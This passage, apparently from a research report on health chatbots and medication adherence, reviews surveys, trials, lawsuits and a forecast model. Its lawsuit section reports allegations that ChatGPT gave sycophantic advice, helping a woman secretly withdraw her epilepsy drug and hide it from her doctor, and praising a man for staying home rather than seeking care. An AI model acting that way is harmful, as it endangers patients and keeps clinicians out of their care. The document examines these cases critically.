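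Chatbot use has grown quickly in China since the experiment. *先问AI再看医生* (2026), in the newspaper 经济观察报 (*Economic Observer*), reports an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people in which 92.0 per cent had asked AI about an illness or for advice on medical care, and 69.7 per cent took its advice to their doctor. The survey was online, so it probably included few farmers. *医生，豆包说你诊断错了* (2026), a magazine feature from 在人间, quotes an estimate that the chatbot Doubao alone handles 20 to 30 million health queries a day, compared with about 13 million daily visits to Chinese hospitals. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from the founder of a rival company.

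If the hospital repeated the experiment now, many patients in the comparison group would consult a chatbot on their own. The two groups' results might then differ little, even if chatbots affected patients as strongly as before. A small effect in a new trial would therefore not show that chatbots had become harmless.

The hospital also supplied this chatbot and encouraged patients to use it, which may be why so many of them told their doctors. In the surveys of people who had found chatbots for themselves, about two-thirds of users had not told a clinician. A doctor who does not know about the chatbot's warning will probably prescribe as usual, leaving the patient with a prescription she doubts. When patients don't tell their doctors, chatbots might therefore affect prescribing less than they did in Sichuan and affect adherence more.

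## Clinical trials of chatbots for visit preparation and treatment support

Clinical trials suggest chatbots can make consultations easier, but provide little evidence on whether patients then follow their treatment. In a small trial of ChatGPT, patients who used it were about as certain of their decisions as patients who did not. A much larger trial found shorter consultations and easier communication, but its chatbot also sent a report to the doctor. Trials of treatment support found large gains in self-reported adherence but small gains in adherence measured from pharmacy records. Most of these trials tested scripted reminder programs rather than chatbots.

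### ChatGPT before or after a first visit

The trial closest to ordinary use took place at a Connecticut hospital. In *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026) randomly assigned 125 patients with prolapse, incontinence or other urinary symptoms to three groups. One group asked ChatGPT-4o about their main concern before their first visit, another asked after the visit, and the third did not use the chatbot. Decisional conflict was low and did not differ between the groups, either immediately or three months later. Patients' understanding of their diagnosis and satisfaction with the visit were also similar.

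The group that used ChatGPT after the visit provides the most relevant evidence on second-guessing, because those patients could check a specialist's advice as soon as they heard it. If ChatGPT had often cast doubt on that advice, their decisional conflict should have risen.

Because the uncertainty scores were low, ChatGPT could not have reduced them much. If the average was 15 out of 100, for example, ChatGPT could have lowered it by at most 15 points but could have raised it by much more. The low scores could therefore hide a benefit, but not a large increase in uncertainty.

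With such a small sample, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction. If the groups were equal, each had about 42 patients, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. With a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 9 points on the scale.

The trial also tested only a single session, and almost none of the patients had used a chatbot for medical questions before. Yet by three months, chatbot use at home was more common in the two groups that had tried ChatGPT. Patients introduced to a chatbot at a clinic may therefore keep using one on their own. Wood and colleagues' surveys covered understanding, decisional conflict and satisfaction, so they do not show whether this continued use affected trust or adherence.

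### A chatbot that briefs the specialist

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two hospitals in western China of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. Patients used PreA alone, used it with help from staff, or went straight to the specialist. The analysis covers 2,069 participants, about a fifth of them relatives or other carers, and 111 specialists.

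Patients who used PreA spent about three and a half minutes answering its questions. PreA then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. Just before the consultation, the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading the report on the patient's phone. For patients who had not used PreA, the report gave only their age and sex.

| Outcome | PreA alone | No PreA |
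|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Physician's attentiveness, rated by patients out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.36 |
| Physician's regard for the patient, rated by patients out of 5 | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| Patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, rated by specialists out of 5 | 3.69 | 1.73 |

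Results were about the same when staff helped. Consultations were 76 seconds shorter with PreA, and reading the fuller report took 11 seconds longer, so specialists saved about a minute per patient. Patients still found the specialists more attentive, perhaps because a doctor who already knows the history can spend the consultation on the patient's concerns.

Patients knew whether they had used PreA, which may have made their ratings more generous. The specialists' rating of the report is less informative, since almost any medical history is more useful than a patient's age and sex. The physician's regard for the patient is the outcome in the table closest to trust. None of the outcomes measures whether patients later followed their treatment.

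PreA did not seem to change the specialists' decisions. A computer program could not reliably tell the clinical notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not, and Tao and colleagues found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. In the Sichuan hospital experiment, by contrast, patients offered a chatbot got fewer prescriptions and more tests. But prescriptions fell by less than five percentage points, and an analysis of written notes could miss a change that small. Many of the specialists' notes were also incomplete. In a sample that Tao and colleagues compared with PreA's reports, roughly a quarter to a third of the notes had no entry for the item they were checking.

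Giving the doctor a report does not always help. In the Berlin trial of the symptom checker Ada, physicians also received a summary, but patients who used the app were no more satisfied than those who did not. However, the Berlin physicians could ignore the summary, whereas the specialists in the PreA trial read and rated every report. The Berlin patients were also fairly satisfied without the app, so there was less room to improve satisfaction than in Chinese consultations of under five minutes.

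### Google's comparison of two chatbots

Google Research tested a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a medical visit but does not brief the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a "visit preparation agent" that asks about the appointment, explains what is likely to happen, suggests questions for the clinician and writes a summary. The researchers offered it through the Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026.

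The control group also used a chatbot. It ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but had only brief instructions to answer health questions, keep a summary, and avoid medical advice, diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The trial therefore compares structured preparation with a plain chatbot and cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot.

In surveys taken straight after the conversation, 73.8 per cent of agent users felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0 per cent of the control group, and 81.4 per cent felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1 per cent. Three clinicians who did not know the study's design judged 67.2 per cent of the agent's conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6 per cent of the control chatbot's. They rated both chatbots similarly safe.

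These differences are less certain than randomised results would normally be, because most participants dropped out or were excluded after randomisation. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 started a conversation and 802 remained in the analysis. Some were excluded because their conversations contained nothing about health, which could depend on how the chatbot had opened the conversation. Of those who started, 50 per cent of the agent's users remained, compared with 42 per cent of the control group. The remaining groups also differed in their plans. 35 per cent of the agent's conversations were about a specialist appointment, compared with 23 per cent of the control chatbot's.

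The trial provides almost no evidence about the visits. Tan and colleagues received 14-day follow-up surveys for only 95 of the 866 conversations, and only 59 of those respondents had seen a clinician. In the agent group, 33 of 46 (72 per cent) had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 9 of 13 (69 per cent) in the control group. With only 13 control respondents, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from about 42 to 87 per cent.

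Patients may also be poor judges of how well prepared they are. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversation. The woman with the aching thighs may come away from a chatbot conversation with a list of questions and feel ready for her appointment, even if the list omits the antibiotic she started last week.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomised people across 11 Chinese provinces to use a chatbot called P&P Care with or without short training videos, and analysed data from 2,113 of them. Those who saw the videos showed more awareness of their health needs in the conversation (2.95 against 2.34 on the researchers' scale). The trial had no usual-care group, the same limitation as Google's, because a shortage of primary care doctors made one impractical.

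### Education about osteoporosis and weight-loss injections

Trials that continue after the visit come closer to measuring adherence. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomised 100 patients on a Chinese orthopaedic ward to learn about their condition from a chatbot called OPBot or from nurses and a handbook. Patients could keep using OPBot after they went home. The researchers analysed results from 88 patients, whom they phoned one, three and six months after discharge.

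The OPBot group scored slightly higher on knowledge when they left hospital, with a median of 80 compared with 75, although OPBot had quizzed them on similar material. Nurses spent a median of 5 minutes teaching each patient in the OPBot group, compared with 23 minutes for the other group.

Patients reported how often they took calcium supplements, ate calcium-rich food, spent time in the sun and exercised. Total adherence scores did not differ clearly between the groups. The OPBot group started with somewhat lower odds of taking supplements, though this could be chance. The odds then fell over time in the control group, to 0.75 times their previous value at each step in the model, and held roughly steady in the OPBot group (0.75 × 1.49 ≈ 1.12). The difference in trend was statistically significant (P = 0.02). Huang and colleagues had named supplement use as the main adherence outcome, which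 needed no correction for multiple comparisons, but elsewhere in the paper they say the result was not significant after correction.

The trial did not measure whether patients took prescribed osteoporosis medicines. It also could not show how a chatbot's advice about medicines affects adherence, because OPBot answered every question about medication or treatment with "Please consult your doctor". The researchers recorded only 85 questions, fewer than two per patient.

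*“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* (Coleman, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and trust. The researchers assigned 43 patients at an Irish hospital who were about to start semaglutide, a weekly weight-loss injection, to a lesson from a talking avatar or a specialist nurse. The avatar followed a script that the researchers had written and checked, so it was not a chatbot built on a language model.

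The 27 patients taught by the avatar scored a median of 10 out of 12 on a knowledge test, compared with 8 for the 16 taught by the nurse, but they trusted their educator less. The median trust score was 7 out of 7 in both groups, but a quarter of the avatar group gave 4.8 or less, while almost everyone taught by the nurse gave 7. The difference came from whether patients thought the educator cared about them and had good intentions, as confidence in the educator's knowledge and skills did not differ significantly.

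Patients in one group rated the avatar and those in the other rated the nurse, so the result does not show that the avatar reduced trust in the clinic's staff. All patients also saw the nurse before going home. The trial does show that knowledge and trust can move in opposite directions, so a trial that measures only knowledge could miss a loss of trust. A patient who remembers the side effects better might be either more or less likely to inject, but Coleman and colleagues did not measure adherence.

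### Adherence in pharmacy records

*Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence among patients* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) pooled six randomised trials with 5,636 participants. Overall, the chatbots improved adherence by 0.69 standard deviations, a substantial effect, but its size depended heavily on how the researchers measured adherence. One trial used two measures, so it appears twice in the table.

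| Measure of adherence | Trials | Improvement in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' own reports | 3 | 1.14 (0.52 to 1.75) |
| Pill counts | 2 | 1.05 (0.86 to 1.25) |
| Proportion of days covered | 2 | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.37) |

If half of patients would adhere without the tool, an improvement of 1.14 standard deviations would raise the share to 87 per cent, and an improvement of 0.13 would raise it to 55 per cent. The trials also differed in patients and tools, so how adherence was measured may not explain the whole gap. But patients who receive daily messages about their tablets have an obvious reason to say they are taking them.

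The two trials that counted pills are not much more reassuring. One had only 28 patients. The other enrolled 439 people with high blood pressure in Pakistan. In that trial, 83 of the 220 patients with the tool were adherent, compared with 2 of the 219 without it. Chen, Fang and colleagues cite adherence rates of 27 to 40 per cent for high blood pressure in general, so the control group's rate of under 1 per cent is hard to believe.

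Most of the tools in these trials sent reminders according to fixed rules. Neither of the two trials with refill data tested a tool that answered patients' questions. The smaller trial followed 182 Americans on statins for a year. Patients who received personalised messages had medicine for 74 per cent of days, compared with 64 per cent for those who did not. The difference of 10 percentage points is large but imprecise, with an interval from about half a point to 20 points.

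The larger trial, Nudge, enrolled patients who were late to refill heart medicines. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Nudge Pragmatic Trial Finds No Improvement in Adherence to Cardiovascular Medications* (2024), it randomised 9,501 people to usual care or to one of three kinds of text message. One kind included a preprogrammed conversational tool that asked patients what was stopping them from refilling. Over 12 months, patients offered this tool had a supply of their medicine for 63.0 per cent of days, compared with 60.6 per cent under usual care. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. CU Anschutz's *New JAMA study shows text messages can be ineffective* reports that refill adherence had improved by five percentage points in the first three months, so a trial that ended then would have reported a success.

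Ordinary messages have effects of about the same size. Drug Topics' *Digital Outreach Improves Statin Adherence in High-Risk Patients* (2026) describes a trial of 20,604 American adults with cardiovascular disease, in which 14.4 per cent of those who received digital messages refilled their statin within 14 days, compared with 12.0 per cent of the others. Gains of two or three percentage points are about as large as the falls that most of the earlier studies of outside information found. A chatbot that puts some patients off their medicines could therefore cancel out the benefit of a clinic's reminders.

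Narayan, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence*, linked use of a language-model chatbot in American sexual health clinics to prescription records. They studied 155,217 adults who could have benefited from PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. New prescriptions went to 19.3 per cent of people who had interacted with the chatbot and 6.1 per cent of those who had not. Among people who started PrEP, 58 per cent of chatbot users returned for a follow-up visit or refill, compared with 32 per cent of non-users.

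Despite the paper's title, these figures do not show that the chatbot improved anything. Narayan and colleagues did not randomise access and could not adjust for differences in motivation or income. They counted anyone who had read a message as a user, and the chatbot automatically sent messages when someone started PrEP or had an appointment coming up. Starting PrEP could therefore make someone a user, even if the chatbot had not influenced their decision to start.

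Randomised trials of question-answering tools are under way. *Generative AI for Medication Counselling and Adherence in Community Pharmacies* (2026), a registered Jordanian trial, will measure adherence after 30 days of treatment when pharmacists supervise an AI's advice. A Hong Kong trial listed on the website Syfrah gives patients a pharmacy chatbot for seven days and includes adherence among its outcomes, but seven days is too short to show whether patients keep taking a long-term medicine.

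### Outcomes that trials rarely measure

Research on communication provides even less evidence on adherence and trust. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025, before the trials of PreA and Google's agent. None was a randomised trial. Eight measured empathy, six measured clarity or the quality of information, and four measured satisfaction or usefulness. Two addressed trust, but only by asking physicians whether the advice was safe or whether they would use it. No study tracked patients' trust over time, and most measured only immediate impressions.

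Richter and colleagues could pool only the results for empathy. In four studies, raters scored AI-written answers about one standard deviation more empathetic than physicians'. In most of the ten studies, people rated prewritten AI answers instead of talking to the AI about their own care. In one of the studies, physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients could not tell which ones.

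Other reviews found similar gaps. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* reports that most studies in the field measured knowledge, attitudes, usability or short-term behaviour. In one of these studies, a scripted tool improved knowledge and adherence but did not lower blood pressure. Of the 19 randomised trials in *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases*, only two tested tools that the reviewers classed as AI, and only five provided data on adherence.

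Dworkin, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Efficacy of the My Personal Health Guide Mobile Phone App*, tested a talking avatar, not a language model, with young African American men living with HIV. They planned to measure the amount of virus in the men's blood, but the pandemic made samples hard to get, so they relied on the men's own reports of adherence. After a month, 91 per cent of the men with the app reported good adherence, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. But data were missing for 39 per cent of the app group and 57 per cent of the control group, and men who had stopped their medicine may have been less likely to answer the phone.

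### Tools that report to the clinician

A chatbot that also informs the clinic may affect adherence differently from one that advises only the patient. Suppose the 70-year-old man on ramipril asks a chatbot about his dizziness and, like most chatbot users, does not tell his doctor. He might stop taking the tablets, and at his next appointment the doctor might add a second drug for his high blood pressure.

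If the chatbot sent a summary to the surgery, a nurse could phone him the next day, check his blood pressure and arrange a lower dose. The clinic could also correct bad advice. Two of OPBot's nurses checked its conversations daily, and staff in the HIV-prevention programme scored the chatbot's messages and sent corrections when needed.

Clinic-linked tools also tend to discuss a narrower range of topics. OPBot referred all medication questions to a doctor, and the HIV-prevention chatbot gave standard education and reminders but no individual clinical advice. Such limits make a tool less likely to talk a patient out of a medicine, but the man on ramipril would get no answer to his question until someone read it. He might also hide that he had already skipped some tablets if he knew his doctor would see the conversation.

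The existing trials do not show how much difference it makes to report chatbot conversations to the clinician. PreA briefed the doctor, and patients found communication easier. The Sichuan hospital's chatbot advised only the patient, and fewer patients intended to comply fully with their doctor's advice. But the two chatbots also differed in purpose and in what they told patients. A better test would give every patient the same chatbot and randomly choose which conversations the clinician receives.

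Results from clinic-linked tools are weak evidence about chatbots that people use on their own. Five of the seven studies that Chen, Fang and colleagues reviewed had safeguards such as alerts to staff, calls to check for side effects or access to a doctor. A patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to stop taking her statin usually has none of these safeguards.

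## Lawsuits and clinicians' accounts of refused or stopped treatment

Most chatbot trials cover a single session or a clinic-supervised tool. The most detailed accounts of patients who relied on a general-purpose chatbot for months come from lawsuits. In two 2026 suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT led a woman to stop her epilepsy medicine and a man to put off going to hospital. Chatbots have also helped some patients get the right diagnosis after doctors had missed it.

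| | Wan | Winters |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 27 October 2026, by her parents | 22 July 2026, by Winters himself |
| Main allegation | ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medicine, encouraged her to hide it from her doctors and explained away warning signs | ChatGPT misdiagnosed his symptoms and discouraged him from seeking care |
| OpenAI's answer | The conversations involved an older model that is now offline, and newer models are better | ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals |
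| Court findings | None reported | None reported |

Both suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* and CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. In February 2026, a California judge coordinated several earlier suits against the company as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, without deciding whether OpenAI is liable.

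### A woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle. The drug that had controlled her epilepsy for over a decade had stopped working, and she sometimes had more than one seizure a day. The New York Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) draws on her complete ChatGPT history. That history contains more than 270,000 messages over three years, according to 凤凰网科技's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's report. It is therefore good evidence of what ChatGPT told her, although readers have seen only the messages that reporters and lawyers chose to quote.

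At first, ChatGPT gave Wan sensible advice about medicines. In May 2025, she asked whether a new antidepressant would affect her thinking and work. ChatGPT suggested that she ask her doctor about one with milder effects on cognition, then helped her compare drugs and write the request. Her doctor, Nicholas Poulos, agreed to change the drug but warned that the dose she wanted was probably too low to work. He told The New York Times that he had not known she was using ChatGPT to write to him.

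Wan then showed the doctor's reply to ChatGPT, which suggested that she let him prescribe the dose he preferred but take smaller amounts on her own. When she asked about cutting up the tablets without telling him, it answered, "yes, you can absolutely do that", and called this a common "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Dupré notes in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (2026) that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term.

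Wan later began to reduce lamotrigine, her epilepsy medicine, which she felt was slowing her speech and thinking. ChatGPT gave her a plan to go from 400 mg a day to zero within weeks. In early February 2026, she stopped responding during a phone call with her father, who thought the seizure lasted longer than her earlier ones. The next day, she asked ChatGPT whether the seizure was serious, and it told her not to worry so much. After stopping the drug completely, she asked whether she should restart it or slow down, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. She died that month, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

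EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether the withdrawal contributed to Wan's death. A link is medically plausible, because stopping an epilepsy drug can cause seizures, and frequent seizures raise the risk of sudden death. But Wan was already at high risk while taking lamotrigine. Her father also knew that she had sometimes changed her medicines herself, so she might have cut the dose without ChatGPT's help.

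It is less likely that she would have followed the same schedule to zero. She had doubts at least twice, and each time ChatGPT encouraged her to continue. Doctors also withdraw lamotrigine gradually, so the plan may have looked responsible to her. But a doctor would normally have a medical reason to stop the drug, and would watch for seizures and consider another treatment.

If Wan kept collecting her usual prescription, her pharmacy records would have shown none of this.

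### A man who stayed at home with blood clots

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had reason to seek advice beyond his doctors. By his account, several of them had largely dismissed his symptoms before he was diagnosed with a gut disorder and chronic prostatitis in 2024. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes his conversations with GPT-4o at length, but his lawyers wrote it and chose the quotations to support his case.

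On 4 June 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later, a worse one forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT told him to take it easy and later diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It added he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

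He spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. On 10 June, he was too dizzy to walk and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing the distance back to his chair, and it explained how to scoot across the floor. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave".

On 13 July, Winters called an ambulance for chest pain and shortness of breath, and doctors found massive clots in both lungs. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

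According to the complaint, the doctors concluded that the clots had formed because Winters had moved so little, which would make ChatGPT's advice to stay in the recliner a possible cause. But the doctors also thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If he already had clots when he first felt dizzy, ChatGPT did not cause them, but it may have delayed their treatment by more than a month. The emergency staff may have missed them too. It is also possible that small clots made him dizzy and weeks in the chair then produced larger ones. He might have stayed in the chair even without ChatGPT's advice, because he felt faint whenever he moved.

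Winters had no agreed treatment for clots, so this is mainly a case of delayed care rather than non-adherence. He came closer to refusing treatment the day after the embolism, when ChatGPT helped him plan to recover at home instead of attending the rehabilitation his doctors recommended. He replied that his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, and ChatGPT told him that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation". He did see occupational therapists, who recorded concerns about the information he was getting from ChatGPT.

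### How the advice changed over months

Both patients at first got the kind of advice OpenAI's rules call for. When Winters asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, ChatGPT explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, it was offering him a treatment plan without that advice. His lawyers present a graph in which such disclaimers become rarer as his use increases. How long he had used ChatGPT may not be the only reason, because his questions also became more personal and OpenAI updated the model several times. Still, Wan's conversations changed in a similar way. ChatGPT at first suggested that she talk to her doctor, and later agreed that she didn't need to tell him.

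These conversations were very different from those in the Sichuan hospital experiment, which were typically single exchanges with a chatbot that tended to caution against medicines. ChatGPT also discouraged Winters from taking medicines at first, but it later approved a combination of two antidepressants with little warning about side effects. When he pointed out the contradiction, it replied that his nervous system had needed to stabilise first. Sycophancy probably explains ChatGPT's advice better than a fixed bias against medicines. It encouraged Wan to take less medicine when she wanted to take less, and praised Winters for staying at home after he had decided not to go to hospital.

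OpenAI responded that Wan had used an older model, which is relevant to the risk patients face now but does not explain what happened to her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a similar response from the company about a fatal overdose. Withdrawing a model also makes its past behaviour harder to investigate, because outside researchers can no longer ask it Wan's questions repeatedly and count how often its answers endorse hiding a dose change.

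### Case reports and disputes in the clinic

Doctors seem to have published few reports of patients who changed a prescribed medicine on a chatbot's advice. The best-known case report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), concerns diet. It describes a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and later had hallucinations.

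The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, and its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. This makes his account more believable, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT told him to eat bromide, because its answer to him might have been about cleaning products.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the Winters case. It describes a patient who relied on ChatGPT's mistaken assessment of his symptoms, which delayed treatment for a brief interruption of the blood supply to his brain. Such an interruption can be a warning sign of a stroke.

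Clinicians also describe patients who contest their advice. Sina Bari, a surgeon, told TechCrunch in January 2026 that after he recommended a medicine, the patient produced a printed ChatGPT conversation that put the drug's risk of causing a pulmonary embolism at 45 per cent. Bari traced the figure to a study of a small group of people with tuberculosis, which did not apply to his patient. An ordinary patient would have struggled to find that mistake, and refusing the drug would be reasonable if the figure were right.

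Bari could correct the error because the patient showed him the printout. Poulos had no such chance, although he had discussed the dose with Wan in writing. Clinicians' anecdotes therefore mostly describe patients who disclose their chatbot use, which most users do not do. Doctors are also more likely to remember a patient who argued with them than one who asked a better question after reading a chatbot's answer.

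### Patients who were right to question a diagnosis

*A boy saw 17 doctors over 3 years for chronic pain* (Holohan, 2023) describes Alex, whose mother could not find a doctor to explain his symptoms. She entered the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place so that it stretches as a child grows. She took the idea to a new neurosurgeon, who saw the problem on the scan and later operated.

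In 2025, Fox News reported the story of Lauren Bannon, who doubted that rheumatoid arthritis explained her stiff fingers. ChatGPT suggested that she ask for a test for Hashimoto's disease, which affects the thyroid. Her doctor thought the disease unlikely because she had no family history of it, but she insisted on the test, and it was positive. A follow-up scan found thyroid cancer. ChatGPT had not suggested cancer, so that discovery was partly luck. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly, and it is uncertain how much harm a later diagnosis would have done.

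These accounts come mainly from patients and their families, without the complete conversations that reporters had in Wan's case. But a specialist or a test confirmed each diagnosis, so they are still reasonable evidence that second-guessing a doctor can help.

Like Wan, Alex's mother and Bannon relied on a chatbot's suggestion over the judgement of doctors, but they each took it to a clinician who could check it. Wan's plan depended on her doctor not finding out, so nobody with medical training had a chance to stop it. Whether a chatbot sends the patient back to a clinician may therefore matter more than whether it agrees with the first clinician.

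In these cases, as in the lawsuits, it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Alex's mother had been searching for three years and would presumably have continued. The eighteenth doctor might have found the problem anyway, in which case ChatGPT only saved time, though that matters a great deal to a child in pain.

### Which cases become public

A complete conversation can show that a chatbot's replies can lead to harm, and which replies those were. This can be enough to justify changing the chatbot. For example, a chatbot should never help a patient secretly stop taking an epilepsy drug, even if only one user in a million asks.

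But the two lawsuits and news stories can't show how often chatbots harm patients in this way. Lawyers look for clients with serious injuries and damaging messages, and journalists look for remarkable stories, including recoveries. Polls on skipped visits cover many more people, but they don't record what happened to them afterwards.

Public cases also over-represent harm that happens quickly. Wan died within weeks of reducing her medicine, so her family could connect the two. If the woman with the aching thighs stops her statin after talking to a chatbot and has a heart attack four years later, her family may never learn about the conversation. Even if they do, they could not tell whether the statin would have prevented that heart attack. Likewise, Schaffer and colleagues could estimate the extra heart attacks and strokes after the Australian television programme, but nobody could identify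 the patients affected.

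## How to forecast and measure the effect on adherence

Nobody has reliably measured how many patients stop or continue a long-term medicine because of a chatbot's answer, so any forecast must combine poll figures with assumptions. Under the central assumptions below, chatbots would reduce the number of adherent patients by 30 per 10,000 over a year. Other reasonable assumptions give anything from 180 more adherent patients to 330 fewer. Randomised trials linked to pharmacy records could narrow that range, but they would have to be very large unless most of the invited patients used the chatbot.

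### A forecast for 10,000 patients

Take 10,000 people on a statin, and count each as adherent if they have the medicine for at least 80 per cent of days over the next year. Suppose that chatbots affect only the patients who ask about the medicine. Some who would have been adherent stop because of the answer, and others who would have stopped continue because of it. The forecast is then:

change in adherent patients = patients × share who ask × (share of askers who continue because of the answer − share of askers who stop because of it)

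In the central case, this is 10,000 × 0.15 × (0.04 − 0.06) = −30.

| | Low case | Central case | High case | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who ask a chatbot about the medicine | 10% | 15% | 30% | Measured in polls, then adjusted |
| Askers who stop because of the answer | 2% | 6% | 12% | Assumed |
| Askers who continue because of the answer | 1% | 4% | 8% | Assumed |
| Patients who stop because of a chatbot | 20 | 90 | 360 | Calculated |
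| Patients who continue because of a chatbot | 10 | 60 | 240 | Calculated |
| Change in adherent patients | −10 | −30 | −120 | Calculated |

Two American polls can be used to estimate the share of older patients who ask a chatbot about their medicine. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22 per cent of adults use chatbots for information about treatments, and that people aged 65 and over are half as likely as adults in general to use them for health. This suggests 11 per cent for older patients. Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of adults had asked AI tools about side effects or dosage. Baby boomers were about two-thirds as likely as adults in general to use AI for medical information (40 against 62 per cent), which suggests 17 per cent for them. Neither poll asked about one particular medicine over one year. Doing so would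 lower the figure, but people who take a tablet every day have more reason to ask.

The share who stop is much less certain. The high value is close to the 11 per cent of *Catalyst* viewers on cholesterol medicines who said they had stopped them. The central value is based on the assumption that about half of those people would have stopped anyway. SingleCare, a prescription discount company, asked about AI in an online survey of 1,000 Americans in March 2026. Of those who had used AI to guide how they took a medicine, 16 per cent had stopped one and 23 per cent had started one.

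These figures are too weak to use in a forecast. The survey covered any medicine, including short courses, and starting a medicine is different from continuing it. SingleCare's results also conflict. It reports that 49 per cent of users changed how they took a medicine, but only the 18 to 24 age group exceeded that figure, and every age group over 34 was well below it.

For the share who continue, the closest evidence comes from studies of reminder tools. Chen, Fang and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.69 standard deviations, which would mean about 25 more adherent patients per 100 if half of patients would adhere without the tool. That is probably far too high for this forecast, because the gains were much smaller in pharmacy records than in patients' own reports, and a general-purpose chatbot does not send reminders. The central case therefore assumes four more adherent patients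 per 100.

The Sichuan hospital experiment gives only an imprecise estimate of the effect on users. Dividing its 4.1-point fall in intended compliance by the 17 per cent take-up gives a fall of 24 points among users, with an interval from about 2 to 46 points. Chen and colleagues also found no matching fall in medicine purchases.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

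| Input | Change in adherent patients at the low value | At the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askers who stop because of the answer | +30 | −120 | 150 |
| Askers who continue because of the answer | −75 | +30 | 105 |
| Patients who ask | −20 | −60 | 40 |

The forecast depends most on the share of patients who stop treatment after asking a chatbot. That share and the share who continue determine whether chatbots raise or lower adherence, while the share who ask affects only the size of the effect. A modest study of what patients do after they ask would therefore improve the forecast more than another poll of chatbot use.

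The central forecast is that adherence will fall by 0.3 percentage points, much less than the 2 to 4 points found in most of the pre-chatbot studies of prescription records. If 15 per cent of patients ask a chatbot, adherence would fall by 2 points only if chatbots made a net 13 of every 100 askers non-adherent. That is slightly more than the high estimate for the share of askers who stop, even if chatbots persuaded nobody to continue.

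The net change in adherence can also be much smaller than the number of patients affected. In the high case, chatbots change what 600 patients do, but the number of adherent patients falls by only 120, because 360 stop and 240 continue who would otherwise have stopped. If those who stop have had heart attacks and those who continue are at low risk, the harm is greater than you would expect from a net fall of 120.

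Matthews and colleagues assumed that people who stopped statins had a 20 per cent risk of a cardiovascular event over ten years and that statins cut this risk by 19 per cent. This implies roughly four extra events for every 100 people who stay off statins for the whole ten years, so the net loss of 30 patients in the central case would mean about one extra event. The number would be lower still because many people restart. A doctor quoted by SingleCare described a patient who stopped metformin, a diabetes medicine, after asking AI about side effects she did not have. She agreed to resume it after the doctor discussed the risks and benefits with her.

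### Randomised encouragement

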